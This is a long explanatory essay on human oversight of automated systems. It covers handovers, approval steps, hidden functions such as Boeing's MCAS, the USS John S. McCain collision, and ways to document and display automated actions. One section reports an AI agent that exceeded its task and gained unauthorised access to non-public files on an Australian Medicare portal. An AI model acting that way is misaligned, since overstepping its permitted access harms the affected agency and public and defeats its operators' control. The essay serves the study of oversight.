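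A laboratory also has less to prove if it can identify the changes the model handles reliably and lets the model act alone only on those. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a method of this kind for AI systems that produce answers. Experts grade answers from a pilot, and the organisation then chooses the rule that releases the most answers without review while keeping the error rate among them below a set limit. The method also limits the chance that the chosen rule exceeds this error rate.

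The laboratory must not choose the limits and test them on the same data. If it picks the half-per-cent limit because no smaller change has failed so far, the lack of failures below that limit is partly a result of how the limit was chosen. *READY or Not* (2026) chose the threshold for unattended work using one set of clinical cases and froze it. It then measured success on a separate set of 375 cases and computed the confidence bound only from those the system would have handled alone.

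### Handing over control

Even a well-tested model will sometimes have to give control back to a human. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) argue that the essential condition for high automation in a nuclear plant is that this transfer carries an acceptable risk. They worked through the ways a transfer can go wrong in either direction. The machine may request a takeover too late, or stop monitoring for trouble before the takeover is complete. The human may take over before understanding the state of the plant, or hand control back while the warning signs are still there. This was a desk analysis that they didn't test on operators, though one of their examples is a real event.

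On the evening of 25 April 2010, a reactor at Arkansas Nuclear One was running at about 19.5% power after refuelling. The neutron detectors outside its core read about 30%, because staff had deliberately set them high for earlier tests. Technicians now had to correct the detectors, but doing so could move the control rods, because the plant's Integrated Control System (ICS) adjusts the rods in response to the detector readings. The calibration procedure therefore required technicians to first ask the control room to put two stations into manual, one for reactor demand and one for the rods.

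According to Entergy's report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Automatic Reactor Protection System Actuation that Resulted in a Reactor Trip* (2010), the lead technician then told an operator, "we are ready to place the ICS to manual." The operator replied, "ICS is in manual", and the technician signed off the step. The reactor demand station was in manual, but the rod station was still in automatic.

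The technicians finished work on the first of four detector channels and began the second. When a technician turned a test switch, the control system registered a large error and withdrew rods for 38 seconds. Indicated power rose to 49.55%, and the separate protection system shut the reactor down. Entergy judged the added risk to the public insignificant.

Both people thought the transfer was complete, but nobody had made it. The job was familiar, since technicians normally did it twice a week. Once the rods began to move, the operators had no time to finish diagnosing the problem, according to a draft NRC notice in Beaulieu (2010), *IN Regarding 2003 Callaway Event*.

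Entergy mainly blamed the failure to follow the procedure. The technician should have read the step aloud word for word, and the operator should have checked the panel and asked a colleague to verify it. The draft notice also cites weak supervision and the lack of a briefing before the job. These criticisms are fair, but the corrective actions in Entergy's report are meetings, oversight, guidance and training, none of which would physically stop a technician from starting the calibration with the rods in automatic.

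Handovers work better when operators get enough warning. Uber's car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the person behind the wheel to act. In the invented control room, the panel should alert operators to take over when losses begin to drift, well before they reach the level at which the beam must stop. The laboratory can use drills to measure how long operators need, and should allow enough time for the slower ones.

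The operator also needs a short summary of the system state, with the reason for the handover, which magnets are away from their usual settings, any suspect readings and the model's latest changes. A complete log since midnight contains all of this, but she would have to search for it while the beam was getting worse.

Next, somebody has to confirm who controls what. The statement "ICS is in manual" failed as a confirmation because "ICS" covered more than one station. The operator should name the magnets she is taking over, read their mode from the panel and confirm it, and the model should keep control until she does. A colleague's check helps only if the colleague can see the evidence. At the River Bend plant in 2008, an operator read out the wrong target from a plan and withdrew six control rods too far. The colleague assigned to check him couldn't easily see the plan on the operator's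 lap and noticed the error only at the seventh rod.

Finally, the system needs a safe fallback in case nobody answers. An accelerator can usually stop the beam. At Arkansas, the protection system was the fallback, and it worked because it did not depend on anyone identifying the mode correctly.

### Keeping operators in practice

Even a good handover gives control to a person who may not have used it for months. One remedy is to let operators see the automation fail in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, gave 24 participants a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail in training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who hadn't, but this experience did not eliminate complacency. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be those who checked least.

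The experiment tested only 24 people in a laboratory, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, and we can't tell how long it would last in a control room. Still, the measure takes little effort to copy. The invented laboratory could use a simulator to feed the tuning model a false intensity reading and let each operator watch the model steer the beam into the wall.

Simulator drills also give operators something to compare the real machine with. Before a shutdown at Diablo Canyon in 2009, the crew rehearsed a draft plan in a simulator. They then began the real shutdown from the same draft, although managers had since approved a revised plan. After two hours, an operator noticed that the plant was not behaving as the simulator had, and a call to the reactor engineer revealed the mistake.

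Drills don't prepare operators for the parts of a task they leave out. At the Callaway plant in 2003, the training just before a shutdown did not cover operation below 10% power or anything after the crew disconnected the turbine. The crew lost effective control of the reactor's power during this unrehearsed part of the shutdown, and they inserted the control rods almost two hours after the chain reaction had died away. Both cases come from the draft notice and neither is an experiment, but they suggest that drills should continue past the expected end of the task.

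Scheduled manual operation is the obvious protection against fading skill, but what the operator practises matters. The airline pilots studied by Casner and colleagues had kept their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires. An accelerator operator who spends an hour a week adjusting magnets by hand may also be practising what she would have remembered anyway. It would be more useful to switch the model off, give her a poor beam and ask her to find out which magnet is responsible. This takes some beam time, which the laboratory should account for when it estimates how much the automation will save.

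Adaptive automation is more flexible than a timetable because it changes the degree of automation during operation in response to conditions such as high workload or poor performance. On a quiet night, the operator of the invented panel could make routine corrections, and the model could take them over again when three alarms sounded at once.

O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed the research for the NRC in *Adaptive Automation*. They found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped operators recognise automation failures and recover from them, but the research on this is limited, even though recovery is the most important question for control rooms.

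Adaptive automation can also confuse the operator. An operator who is busy enough to trigger a change of mode is likely to miss the change. She may then repeat a correction that the model is already making, or wait for one that the model has just left to her. O'Hara and Higgins report that adaptive systems are more effective when they follow the etiquette of a human crew. In the invented control room, the panel could announce each transfer and wait for her to acknowledge it before giving her a task.

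Workload also tends to be highest when the machine is in an unusual state. If high workload automatically gives the model more authority, the model may therefore gain authority when there is the least evidence that it performs well. The laboratory can prevent this by letting the panel move only between stages that the model has already passed for the current conditions.

### When approval becomes a formality

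Two similar American weapons show how much depends on the organisation that operates them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. Both have a mode in which the system picks out threats and a person orders the launch, and another in which it fires unless a person stops it.

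The US Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for its Patriot missile system, partly because a ballistic missile leaves little time for a decision. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War. Critics said that the Army's training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, coalition aircraft were misidentified, and three people were killed in total.

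The Navy favoured human control of Aegis. Several qualified sailors help to identify a radar track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment that recognises friendly aircraft may be faulty. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

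These cases can't establish which policy is safer, because there are few accidents and the comparison doesn't count the ones each policy prevented. The Navy manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* incident, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained.

The Patriot and *Vincennes* incidents support a serious objection to staged authority. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track, so the approval step did not prevent the mistake. The *Vincennes* crew overrode correct information, which shows that human judgement can also make the result worse. According to this objection, an approval stage slows down a good system, creates false confidence in a bad one and leaves the operator to take the blame.

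Whether the objection holds depends on how much harm a bad change does compared with missing a good one. Suppose the tuning model makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are bad. The operator catches three of the 10, close to the one-third detection rate that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found for steady automation, and also declines 20 good proposals. Requiring approval is then worthwhile only if a bad change does about seven times as much harm as missing a good one. That is probably true of a large change that could send the beam into the wall, but it may not be true of a tiny correction. For tiny corrections, the laboratory would then do better to let the model act alone within tight limits and save the operator's attention for the other proposals.

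The detection rate can change, however. Patriot's operators had rote training, a default that favoured the machine and, against missiles, very little time. Experimenters can change all three in a laboratory. In Bahner's experiment, people who had experienced failures checked more. Endsley and Kiris's results also suggest that taking part in decisions helps operators maintain their understanding, so requiring their approval can have some value even when they rarely decline anything.

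Legal duties of human oversight may keep an approval step in place, but only measurement can show whether it works. The invented laboratory could plant a few wrong proposals each month and count how many the operator catches, with the panel set to block any she accepts. It could also check whether she was right to decline the other proposals she turned down. If she catches almost none of the planted errors, the model has in practice been running in act mode. The laboratory should then either give her the time and training to check proposals or demand the evidence needed to let the model act alone.

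## Automation that operators do not know about

Approval steps, vetoes and takeover drills all depend on the operator knowing that the automation exists. Operators don't know about sneaky automation, so they can misread the machine even when they are rested, skilled and attentive.

### Four ways to lose track of a function

A manufacturer may leave an automated function out of the manuals and the training. Suppose a laboratory's magnet controllers have an undocumented function that cuts the current by 3% whenever a coil's temperature sensor reads high. If one sensor fails and reads high all day, the operator sees a weak magnet, suspects the power supply and turns up the current, but the controller cuts the new value by 3% too.

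Describing an automatic function in the manual does little good if nothing on the panel changes when the function acts. Suppose the manual describes the temperature rule, and the operator learned it for an exam two years ago. When the beam weakens at four in the morning, she has to remember the rule without a prompt. She thinks of a faulty power supply first because she has dealt with several, and she turns the current up, just as she would have done without the manual.

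Staff also add functions without recording them, such as a script that restarts a device or a feedback loop that holds a reading steady. Language models may make this more common. In *GAIA*, Mayet (2024) connected a language model to the control system at DESY, a German accelerator laboratory, so that it could answer operators' questions, act on the machine or write control scripts. Mayet expects this to make work simpler and faster for new and experienced operators, and it may well do so. But if operators can get a script with one typed request, and recording it takes as long as before, more scripts will probably go unrecorded.

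Finally, a supplier may change the software without changing its name. If the company that maintains the tuning model installs a new version overnight, the operator sees the beam respond differently and looks for the cause in the accelerator.

In all these cases, the operator looks for the cause among the things she knows about. Suppose the beam keeps sliding back after she moves it. She can think of only two explanations, and gives a drifting power supply a probability of 75% and a faulty position monitor 25%. Further evidence can shift belief from one to the other, but Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, never raises an explanation that started at zero, such as automation she doesn't know about. A careful operator who gathers more evidence may therefore only become more confident in a wrong answer.

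She then acts on that answer, usually by pushing the machine back to where it was. A function that holds some quantity at a target cancels her push as it would any other disturbance.

### An operator and a script on the same magnet

Last winter, a physicist at the invented laboratory wrote a short script to keep the beam centred in the pipe at one position monitor. Once a minute, the script reads how far the beam is off centre and adjusts the current in one steering magnet to remove half of that offset. The script solved his problem, and he moved to another project. He never documented it, and it is still running.

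A current of 10.0 amperes (A) centres the beam, and each extra 0.1 A moves it 1 mm to the right. Tonight the operator wants the beam 2 mm to the right, where downstream losses are lower. Her panel shows the setting she entered and the current measured in the magnet, but not the script's correction.

| Step | Operator's setting (A) | Script's correction (A) | Current in the magnet (A) | Beam position (mm) |
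|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Operator moves the beam | 10.2 | 0 | 10.2 | +2 |
| Script acts | 10.2 | −0.1 | 10.1 | +1 |
| Operator corrects | 10.3 | −0.1 | 10.2 | +2 |
| Script acts | 10.3 | −0.2 | 10.1 | +1 |
| Operator corrects | 10.4 | −0.2 | 10.2 | +2 |
| Script acts | 10.4 | −0.3 | 10.1 | +1 |

In each further round, she adds 0.1 A and the script takes 0.1 A away. After ten rounds, the setting is 11.1 A but the magnet is getting 10.1 A. The supply looks exactly as if it is failing, because it delivers 1 A less than the setting and the gap widens every minute.

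She calls a technician, who stops the beam to test the supply. With no beam to measure, the script resets its correction to zero. The supply delivers 11.1 A as requested, and the technician finds no fault. When the beam returns, it is 11 mm off centre and may hit the wall.

*Neural Networks for Modeling and Control of Particle Accelerators* (2016) explains that experienced operators are good at this work because they remember earlier states of the machine and what they did in them, and because they plan their next actions from a mental model. These strengths can mislead them when a script they don't know about is running. If an operator notes that a setting of 10.4 A gave a good beam, the note will be wrong on any night when the script has a different correction stored.

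She could have found a clue by leaving the magnet alone for a few minutes. The beam would have moved from 1 mm off centre to 0.5 mm, then 0.25 mm, and settled in the centre, where a drifting power supply would be unlikely to leave it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Within five months, two 737 MAX airliners crashed after a function that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals pushed their noses down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

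The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). Part of Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted, and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still high, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again five seconds later.

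The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but a high reading from either one was enough to trigger MCAS. Indonesia's investigators found that MCAS on flight 610 had relied on a single sensor that gave false information, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. They judged its design and certification inadequate and noted that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had included information about MCAS.

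The US House Transportation Committee (2020) found that Boeing had intentionally omitted MCAS from the pilots' manuals. According to the committee's account, quoted by the trade site AirInsight, Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016 so that it also worked at low speeds. Hours after the redesign was approved, Boeing asked the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to let it remove references to MCAS from the crew operations manual, and the FAA agreed. AirInsight adds that Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra pilot training, partly because of a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines. The committee's *Final Committee Report* states that Boeing also rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS, so pilots had no description of the function and no display that would reveal it.

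The aircraft that crashed as flight 610 had the same problem on its previous flight, with a different crew. The left sensor read about 20° higher than the right. The captain's control column shook, which warns of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the left differed from those on the right. After the flaps retracted, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The crew reversed the movement with the trim switches, and after this had happened several times they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself.

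The captain then disconnected the electric trim with two cutout switches. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The NTSB's list of what he reported to an engineer after landing includes the airspeed and altitude alerts and a pressure warning light, but not the automatic trimming.

The crew of flight 610 got the same false reading and the same alerts. The stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed the nose up, but about five seconds later the stabiliser moved nose-down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, but they only partly countered the last few.

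MCAS could not act while the flaps were extended. The crew had found a configuration that stopped the trimming, but they could not have learned from their manuals to stay in it.

Pilots had a procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself, the runaway stabiliser procedure, which used the cutout switches. Boeing assumed that crews would recognise continuous nose-down trimming as a runaway, but MCAS trimmed intermittently. It stopped when a pilot used the trim switches, then waited five seconds before it could trim again, so the problem could appear solved each time to someone who had never heard of MCAS. An older function, the speed trim system, also moved the stabiliser automatically, so movement alone did not necessarily mean a fault. The conflicting airspeed and altitude readings suggested an instrument problem. A sensor was indeed faulty, but that didn't explain why the nose kept going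 down.

Boeing had tested how pilots would react, but under easier conditions. In an engineering simulator, its testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the false sensor reading behind it, so the pilots experienced no shaking column or conflicting instruments. Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". The House committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond to MCAS, with consequences described as catastrophic. Boeing's design assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds, and the company did not tell the FAA about the test.

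Pilots had more information by the time of the Ethiopian crash, because the FAA had ordered a revision of the flight manual on 7 November 2018. The revision described the repeated nose-down trimming that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause, and included an instruction to move the trim switches to the cutout position and leave them there. The Ethiopian crew discussed these switches, and the flight recorder data suggest that they used them after the second automatic movement. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder showed two brief nose-up inputs from the trim switches on the control column, so someone had probably reconnected the electric trim. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again.

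The omission of MCAS from the manuals doesn't fully explain what happened, since one crew landed safely without knowing about it and another crashed after the FAA had changed the manual. In this document, the NTSB draws conclusions about the number of simultaneous alerts and Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses, but does not assess the omission. Still, a proper description would have told the Lion Air crews that the trimming would resume after five seconds, that a single bad sensor could cause it, and that it stopped when the flaps were out. The crews either had to discover these facts in flight or never learned them.

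Boeing later changed the software so that MCAS acts only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can always override it with the control column, and Boeing promised to update the manuals and training.

### The USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, in the crowded Singapore Strait, the crew of the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* responded to a failure that hadn't happened. The commanding officer had seen that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at once, so he ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles at the lee helm, a neighbouring station, while the helmsman kept steering.

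Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* reports that while moving control of the throttles, the sailors accidentally moved the steering to the lee helm as well. They also uncoupled the two throttles, so each controlled only one propeller shaft. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right against the current. His wheel no longer had any effect, the ship began to turn slowly left, and he reported a loss of steering.

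The commanding officer ordered the ship to slow down. The lee helmsman pulled back the left throttle, not knowing that the right one would stay where it was, and the imbalance turned the ship left faster. Then a sailor at the emergency steering station in the stern took control. The rudder setting at that station was already 33° to the left, so the rudder swung hard left. Five minutes after the order to split the controls, the destroyer collided with the tanker *Alnic MC*. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

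Steering was available throughout, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019). Slowing down and steering from the stern are reasonable responses to broken steering, but here they made the situation worse. According to the NTSB's findings, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, the crew would have regained control and probably avoided the collision if they had pressed an emergency button on the ship's control console when they thought they had lost steering.

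This is a case of mode confusion. The crew changed the system state themselves without realising it, whereas on the 737 MAX a hidden function worked against the crew. The sailors were poorly equipped to notice the change because the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations, and the training did not ensure that they could do it. The ship was steering in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. The NTSB also found that the touch screens' design had made such errors more likely and that the sailors, especially the lee helmsman, were acutely fatigued.

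At first, the Navy blamed the crew. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, notes that the Navy's own review also criticised designers for adding automation without considering operators trained on older equipment. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to poor training and procedures.

### How often automation surprises pilots

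A survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots gives an estimate of how often automation surprises them, which accidents alone can't show. *Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017) analysed the questionnaires, which asked about the last time a pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 pilots reported an event. *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts), a companion paper on the same survey, estimated that a pilot has about three such surprises a year, or roughly one in every 110 flights at the sample's median of 28 flights a month.

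In 90% of the surprises, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one surprise led to aircraft damage. De Boer and Dekker estimate that about once every three years, each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report.

Of the pilots who said how they had discovered the surprise, 89% had noticed it themselves. An alerting system had warned 7%, and a fellow pilot had pointed it out to 5%. Pilots could only report surprises that someone had noticed, so the 89% doesn't show that they catch most of them. The survey misses cases where an undocumented function has no visible effect, or where the crew blames its effect on turbulence. It measures how often automation puzzles pilots, and only some of those cases involve functions that they had no way of knowing about.

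The pilots' explanations are more relevant to the accelerator operator and her power supply. Pilots named a system malfunction as a cause in 63% of the events. De Boer and Dekker attribute most of these reports to gaps in the pilots' mental models, since certified aircraft systems seldom break. If they are right, pilots often blame equipment that is working as designed. A questionnaire can't confirm this, and a malfunction and a gap in the pilots' knowledge can occur together, as on the Lion Air flights, where a sensor gave false readings and the pilots had no description of the function that used them.

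The survey is weaker evidence for another of de Boer and Dekker's conclusions, that poor understanding causes more surprises than excessive trust. They report that pilots blamed too much trust 38 times, or 12%, but that is 12% of the 315 causes pilots ticked and 21% of the 180 events. The 63% for malfunctions must be a share of events, because 63% of 315 is about 198, which is more than the number of events. If the 19% for lack of knowledge about aircraft systems is also a share of events, pilots blamed it about as often as they blamed too much trust.

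The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers, so it has the usual limits of such data. Respondents also seem to have taken their surprises calmly, since 59% said that their trust in the automation hadn't changed. This could be a sensible response to a harmless event with a known explanation, or it could mean that many pilots carry on without finding out what the automation did.

### When a supplier changes the model

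An AI service usually runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can change it without changing anything in the control room. Suppose the invented laboratory rents a language model that reads the night's alarms and suggests which to handle first. The supplier might put a new version behind the same name. It might also use a router, which sends requests that look easy to a smaller, cheaper model, or a fallback model, which answers when the usual one is overloaded. If the panel shows only the product name, the operator can't tell which model or version made the suggestions.

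The operator is likely to blame something else in each case. When a new version of the model is installed, the suggestions change overnight and stay changed, so she may look for a change in the accelerator. A router can send two nearly identical requests to different models, and she may blame her wording for the difference in quality. A fallback model may answer only at busy times, and she may conclude that the alarms on those nights were unusually difficult.

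Her workaround can then cause a new problem. If a new version ranks vacuum alarms too low, she might add a standing instruction to put them first. Once the supplier corrects the ranking, again without notice, her instruction pushes those alarms too high. She and the supplier are correcting the same output against each other, as she and the script did with the magnet.

Routing also weakens the evidence from a trial. If a router sent only a tenth of the requests to a smaller model, a trial without failures provides little evidence about that model, just as it provides little about rare restarts. The bound on the overall failure rate holds only while each model receives the same share of requests as in the trial. If a fallback model never ran during the trial, the trial provides no evidence about its failure rate.

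Undisclosed changes to automated systems predate AI services. Boeing's 2016 redesign extended MCAS to new conditions, and the pilots did not learn of either version. The Naval Safety Command drew a similar lesson from the *McCain*, whose lee helmsman had come from a cruiser with a very different control console. It warns that training on one version of a system may not prepare a sailor to operate another safely, and it asks whether upgrades come with new training. The comparison with AI is limited because a sailor can see that a console looks different, while an AI model can be replaced without any change to the operator's screen.

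A laboratory can avoid changes by the supplier if it runs its own copy of a model. Mayet used an open-weights model, whose trained parameters can be downloaded, and a stored copy stays the same until somebody replaces it. A colleague who replaces it can still forget to tell the operators.

Publishing the change solves only part of the problem. If a supplier's documentation explains the router but the screen doesn't show which model answered, the operator is in the same position as she was with the temperature rule she learned for an exam. She knows that another model might have answered, but not whether it did this time.

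### An agent that exceeded its instructions

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes this agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It reached the files early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

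OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of its agents' runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, another 29 days later, on 10 September. Agency staff first saw the email on 11 September. They confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

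According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records and that its models "took actions we did not intend". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay in notifying the government and said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

An agent that exceeds its instructions is different from an undocumented function. Boeing's engineers designed MCAS and the physicist wrote the script, so somebody could have described either one to the operators in advance. By OpenAI's account, nobody intended its agent to enter those files, so there was no such function to document. The company could have documented the agent's task, its permissions and the general risk that it might go beyond them. People would then know what to watch for, but stopping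 the agent takes limits on what it can reach and someone who can notice and intervene when it tries to go further.

The distinction is less clear from Services Australia's position. The agency did not run the agent and did not know that it had acted on the agency's system, so its staff were as uninformed as an operator with an unrecorded script. By 12 August, however, people at OpenAI knew what the agent had done and could have told Services Australia, which went without that information for the next 29 days.

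## Making automated actions visible and documented

With most hidden automation, someone knows what the operator doesn't, as Boeing's engineers and the physicist in the invented laboratory did. Getting that information to the control room takes fairly ordinary engineering, but it slows down people who like to write their own tools and adds to screens that operators already find crowded.

### Registers, tags and control of a device

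The invented laboratory could start with a register of every automated function that can change something on the machine. If the physicist had registered his beam-centring script, the entry might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keeps the beam centred at one position monitor |
| Owner | The physicist, with a named deputy |
| Input | Beam position, once a minute |
| Output | Current in one steering magnet, up to 0.5 A either way |
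| When the beam is off | Resets its correction to zero |
| Off switch | Button on the steering page, which freezes the current at its present value |

Filling in the form would have made him choose a limit. The script had none, so its correction reached a full ampere after ten rounds. The entry on what happens when the beam is off would have warned the technician that stopping the beam changes the magnet current. The form would also have given the operator someone to call at night, even after the physicist moved to another project.

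Fermilab has done something similar for its control room software. *Bridging the Gap Between Modern UX Design and Particle Accelerator Control Room* describes how a team mapped every accelerator application to its users and the function it supports, partly to make sure that the modernisation left none out. But such a map could easily omit a script that runs in the background and has no users.

People forget to update registers, so the control system should enforce this one. The laboratory can give each registered program its own credentials and set the magnets to accept commands only from those programs. *The dynamics of belief* (Beggs and Tucker, 2022) proposes a similar restriction in a general theory of complex systems. Designers can limit the information and actions available to part of a system by limiting the data sources and devices it can reach.

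A change tag records who or what changed a setting, when, and by how much. With tags, the operator who moved the beam 2 mm to the right would have seen within a minute that a script had taken 0.1 A off the magnet, and she would have had no reason to suspect the power supply. The control system has to identify each program by its own credentials, because if a script logs in under the operators' shared account, the tags will attribute its changes to the operators. Tags must also cover the final current value sent to the supply. The script added its correction after the operator's setting, so tags on the setting alone would have recorded only her changes.

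Tags reveal a conflict only once it has started. The control system can prevent conflicts by letting only one program or person control each device at a time, though it must still accept commands from the protection system. The panel shows who or what has control, and the operator can always take over. When she takes over the steering magnet, the control system stops the script and adds the script's stored correction to her setting, so the current stays the same and the beam doesn't jump. If a program stops responding, its control of a device should expire.

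Even then, two controllers can counteract each other by using different magnets. If the operator moves the beam with a magnet further upstream, the script can move it back with its own magnet, and the rule allows both actions. The laboratory therefore also needs to make one controller responsible for the beam position at the monitor.

Announcing mode changes helps with mistakes like the accidental transfer of steering between stations on the *John S. McCain*. The announcement should appear at both stations, and only after the equipment has confirmed the change. An announcement triggered by the button press could report a change that the equipment never made. Operators will soon ignore the announcements if there are too many, so they should be limited to changes in who controls what, with other changes recorded only in the log.

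When developers retrain the tuning model, operators can't tell from a new version number how its behaviour has changed. The developers can find out by giving the old and new versions the same recorded readings. Suppose the two versions make the same proposal in 970 of 1,000 situations, and nearly all of the other 30 are restarts. The change notice should describe what the new version does at a restart, and each operator should practise a restart with it before it goes live. If a supplier runs the model, the laboratory needs a contract that guarantees advance notice and access to both versions for long enough to compare them.

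### Finding mode confusion before operators do

Operators often discover a confusing mode when it misleads them. Around 2000, in work on aircraft autopilots, the computer scientist John Rushby and, separately, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann showed how analysts could find such modes in advance. The analyst describes both the machine and the operator's mental model of it as state machines, each a list of modes with a rule for what each event does in each mode. The analyst then runs the two together and looks for any reachable point where the same action produces different responses.

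Suppose the developers of the invented tuning model worry that the beam will drift when an operator switches the model off. They add an auto-correct mode, which holds the magnets where the model left them, but they don't show it on the panel. Leaving out advise mode to keep the example small, the machine works like this:

| Machine's mode | Panel reads | After pressing "act" | After pressing "off" | If the operator moves a magnet |
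|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Act | Off | It stays |
| Act | Act | Act | Auto-correct | It moves back |
| Auto-correct | Off | Act | Off | It moves back |

The operator thinks the model has only two modes, off and act. She believes that pressing "off" always switches it off, and that a magnet she moves will then stay where she put it.

Let m be the machine's mode and u the mode the operator believes it is in. An event e changes the pair (m, u) to (δ(m, e), γ(u, e)), where δ is the machine's rule and γ is the operator's. The analysis starts from (off, off) and follows every event from every new pair until no new pairs appear. It flags a pair if some action would produce one response from the machine and another in the operator's mental model. Three machine modes and two believed modes make six possible pairs, of which three are reachable:

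| How to get there | Machine's mode | Operator believes | Moved magnet | Operator predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Off | Off | Stays | Stays |
| Press "act" | Act | Act | Moves back | Moves back |
| Press "act", then "off" | Auto-correct | Off | Moves back | Stays |

The analysis flags the last pair and gives the shortest sequence of steps that leads to it. An ordinary acceptance test could easily miss the problem, because if the tester starts the machine, leaves it off and moves a magnet, the magnet stays. An operator who encounters the problem might not learn much either. If she presses "off" again to be sure, the machine really does switch off, and the odd behaviour stops without an explanation.

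Describing auto-correct in the manual would add a third mode to the operator's mental model, which would then match the machine. But she would still have to remember which buttons she had pressed, and the operator on the next shift would find a panel reading "off" without knowing how it got there. If auto-correct also ended by itself once the beam had been steady for a while, even an operator with a perfect memory couldn't tell which mode the machine was in unless she could see that condition being met. The designers would have to display the mode or remove it.

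Beggs and Tucker propose showing operators the current mode, whether it still suits the situation, and which mode the system is likely to enter next. They support this with mathematics and worked cases but don't test it on operators.

Formal analysis also has limits. The analyst has to describe the machine's behavior from its code, because an incomplete manual would omit the same mode that the operator doesn't know about, and the comparison wouldn't reveal the mismatch. The mental model should come from talking to operators, whose beliefs may differ from what the manual teaches. The number of states also grows quickly. Twenty functions that can each be on or off have more than a million combinations, so analysts search them with software called a model checker. A neural network's choice of magnet currents doesn't reduce to a short table, so the analysis can cover the modes and permissions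 around the tuning model but can't predict its next adjustment.

### Experiments with operators in nuclear simulators

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested a display that showed operators what automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. They ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, and the display helped in only two.

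Those two studies examined automation of individual components, such as interlocks, controllers and protective functions. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and dedicated displays let operators monitor controllers and programs in detail. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, summarises the results. With more transparent automation, crews responded faster to minor and major upsets, detected more deviations in the process and achieved more of their goals. They also found the task less complex.

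The crews' ratings of their own situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the crews heard spoken messages about which equipment had failed and why. The feedback in the first experiment covered only what had failed. This suggests that explaining why equipment failed improves awareness, but the two experiments may have differed in other ways, and self-rated awareness is unreliable.

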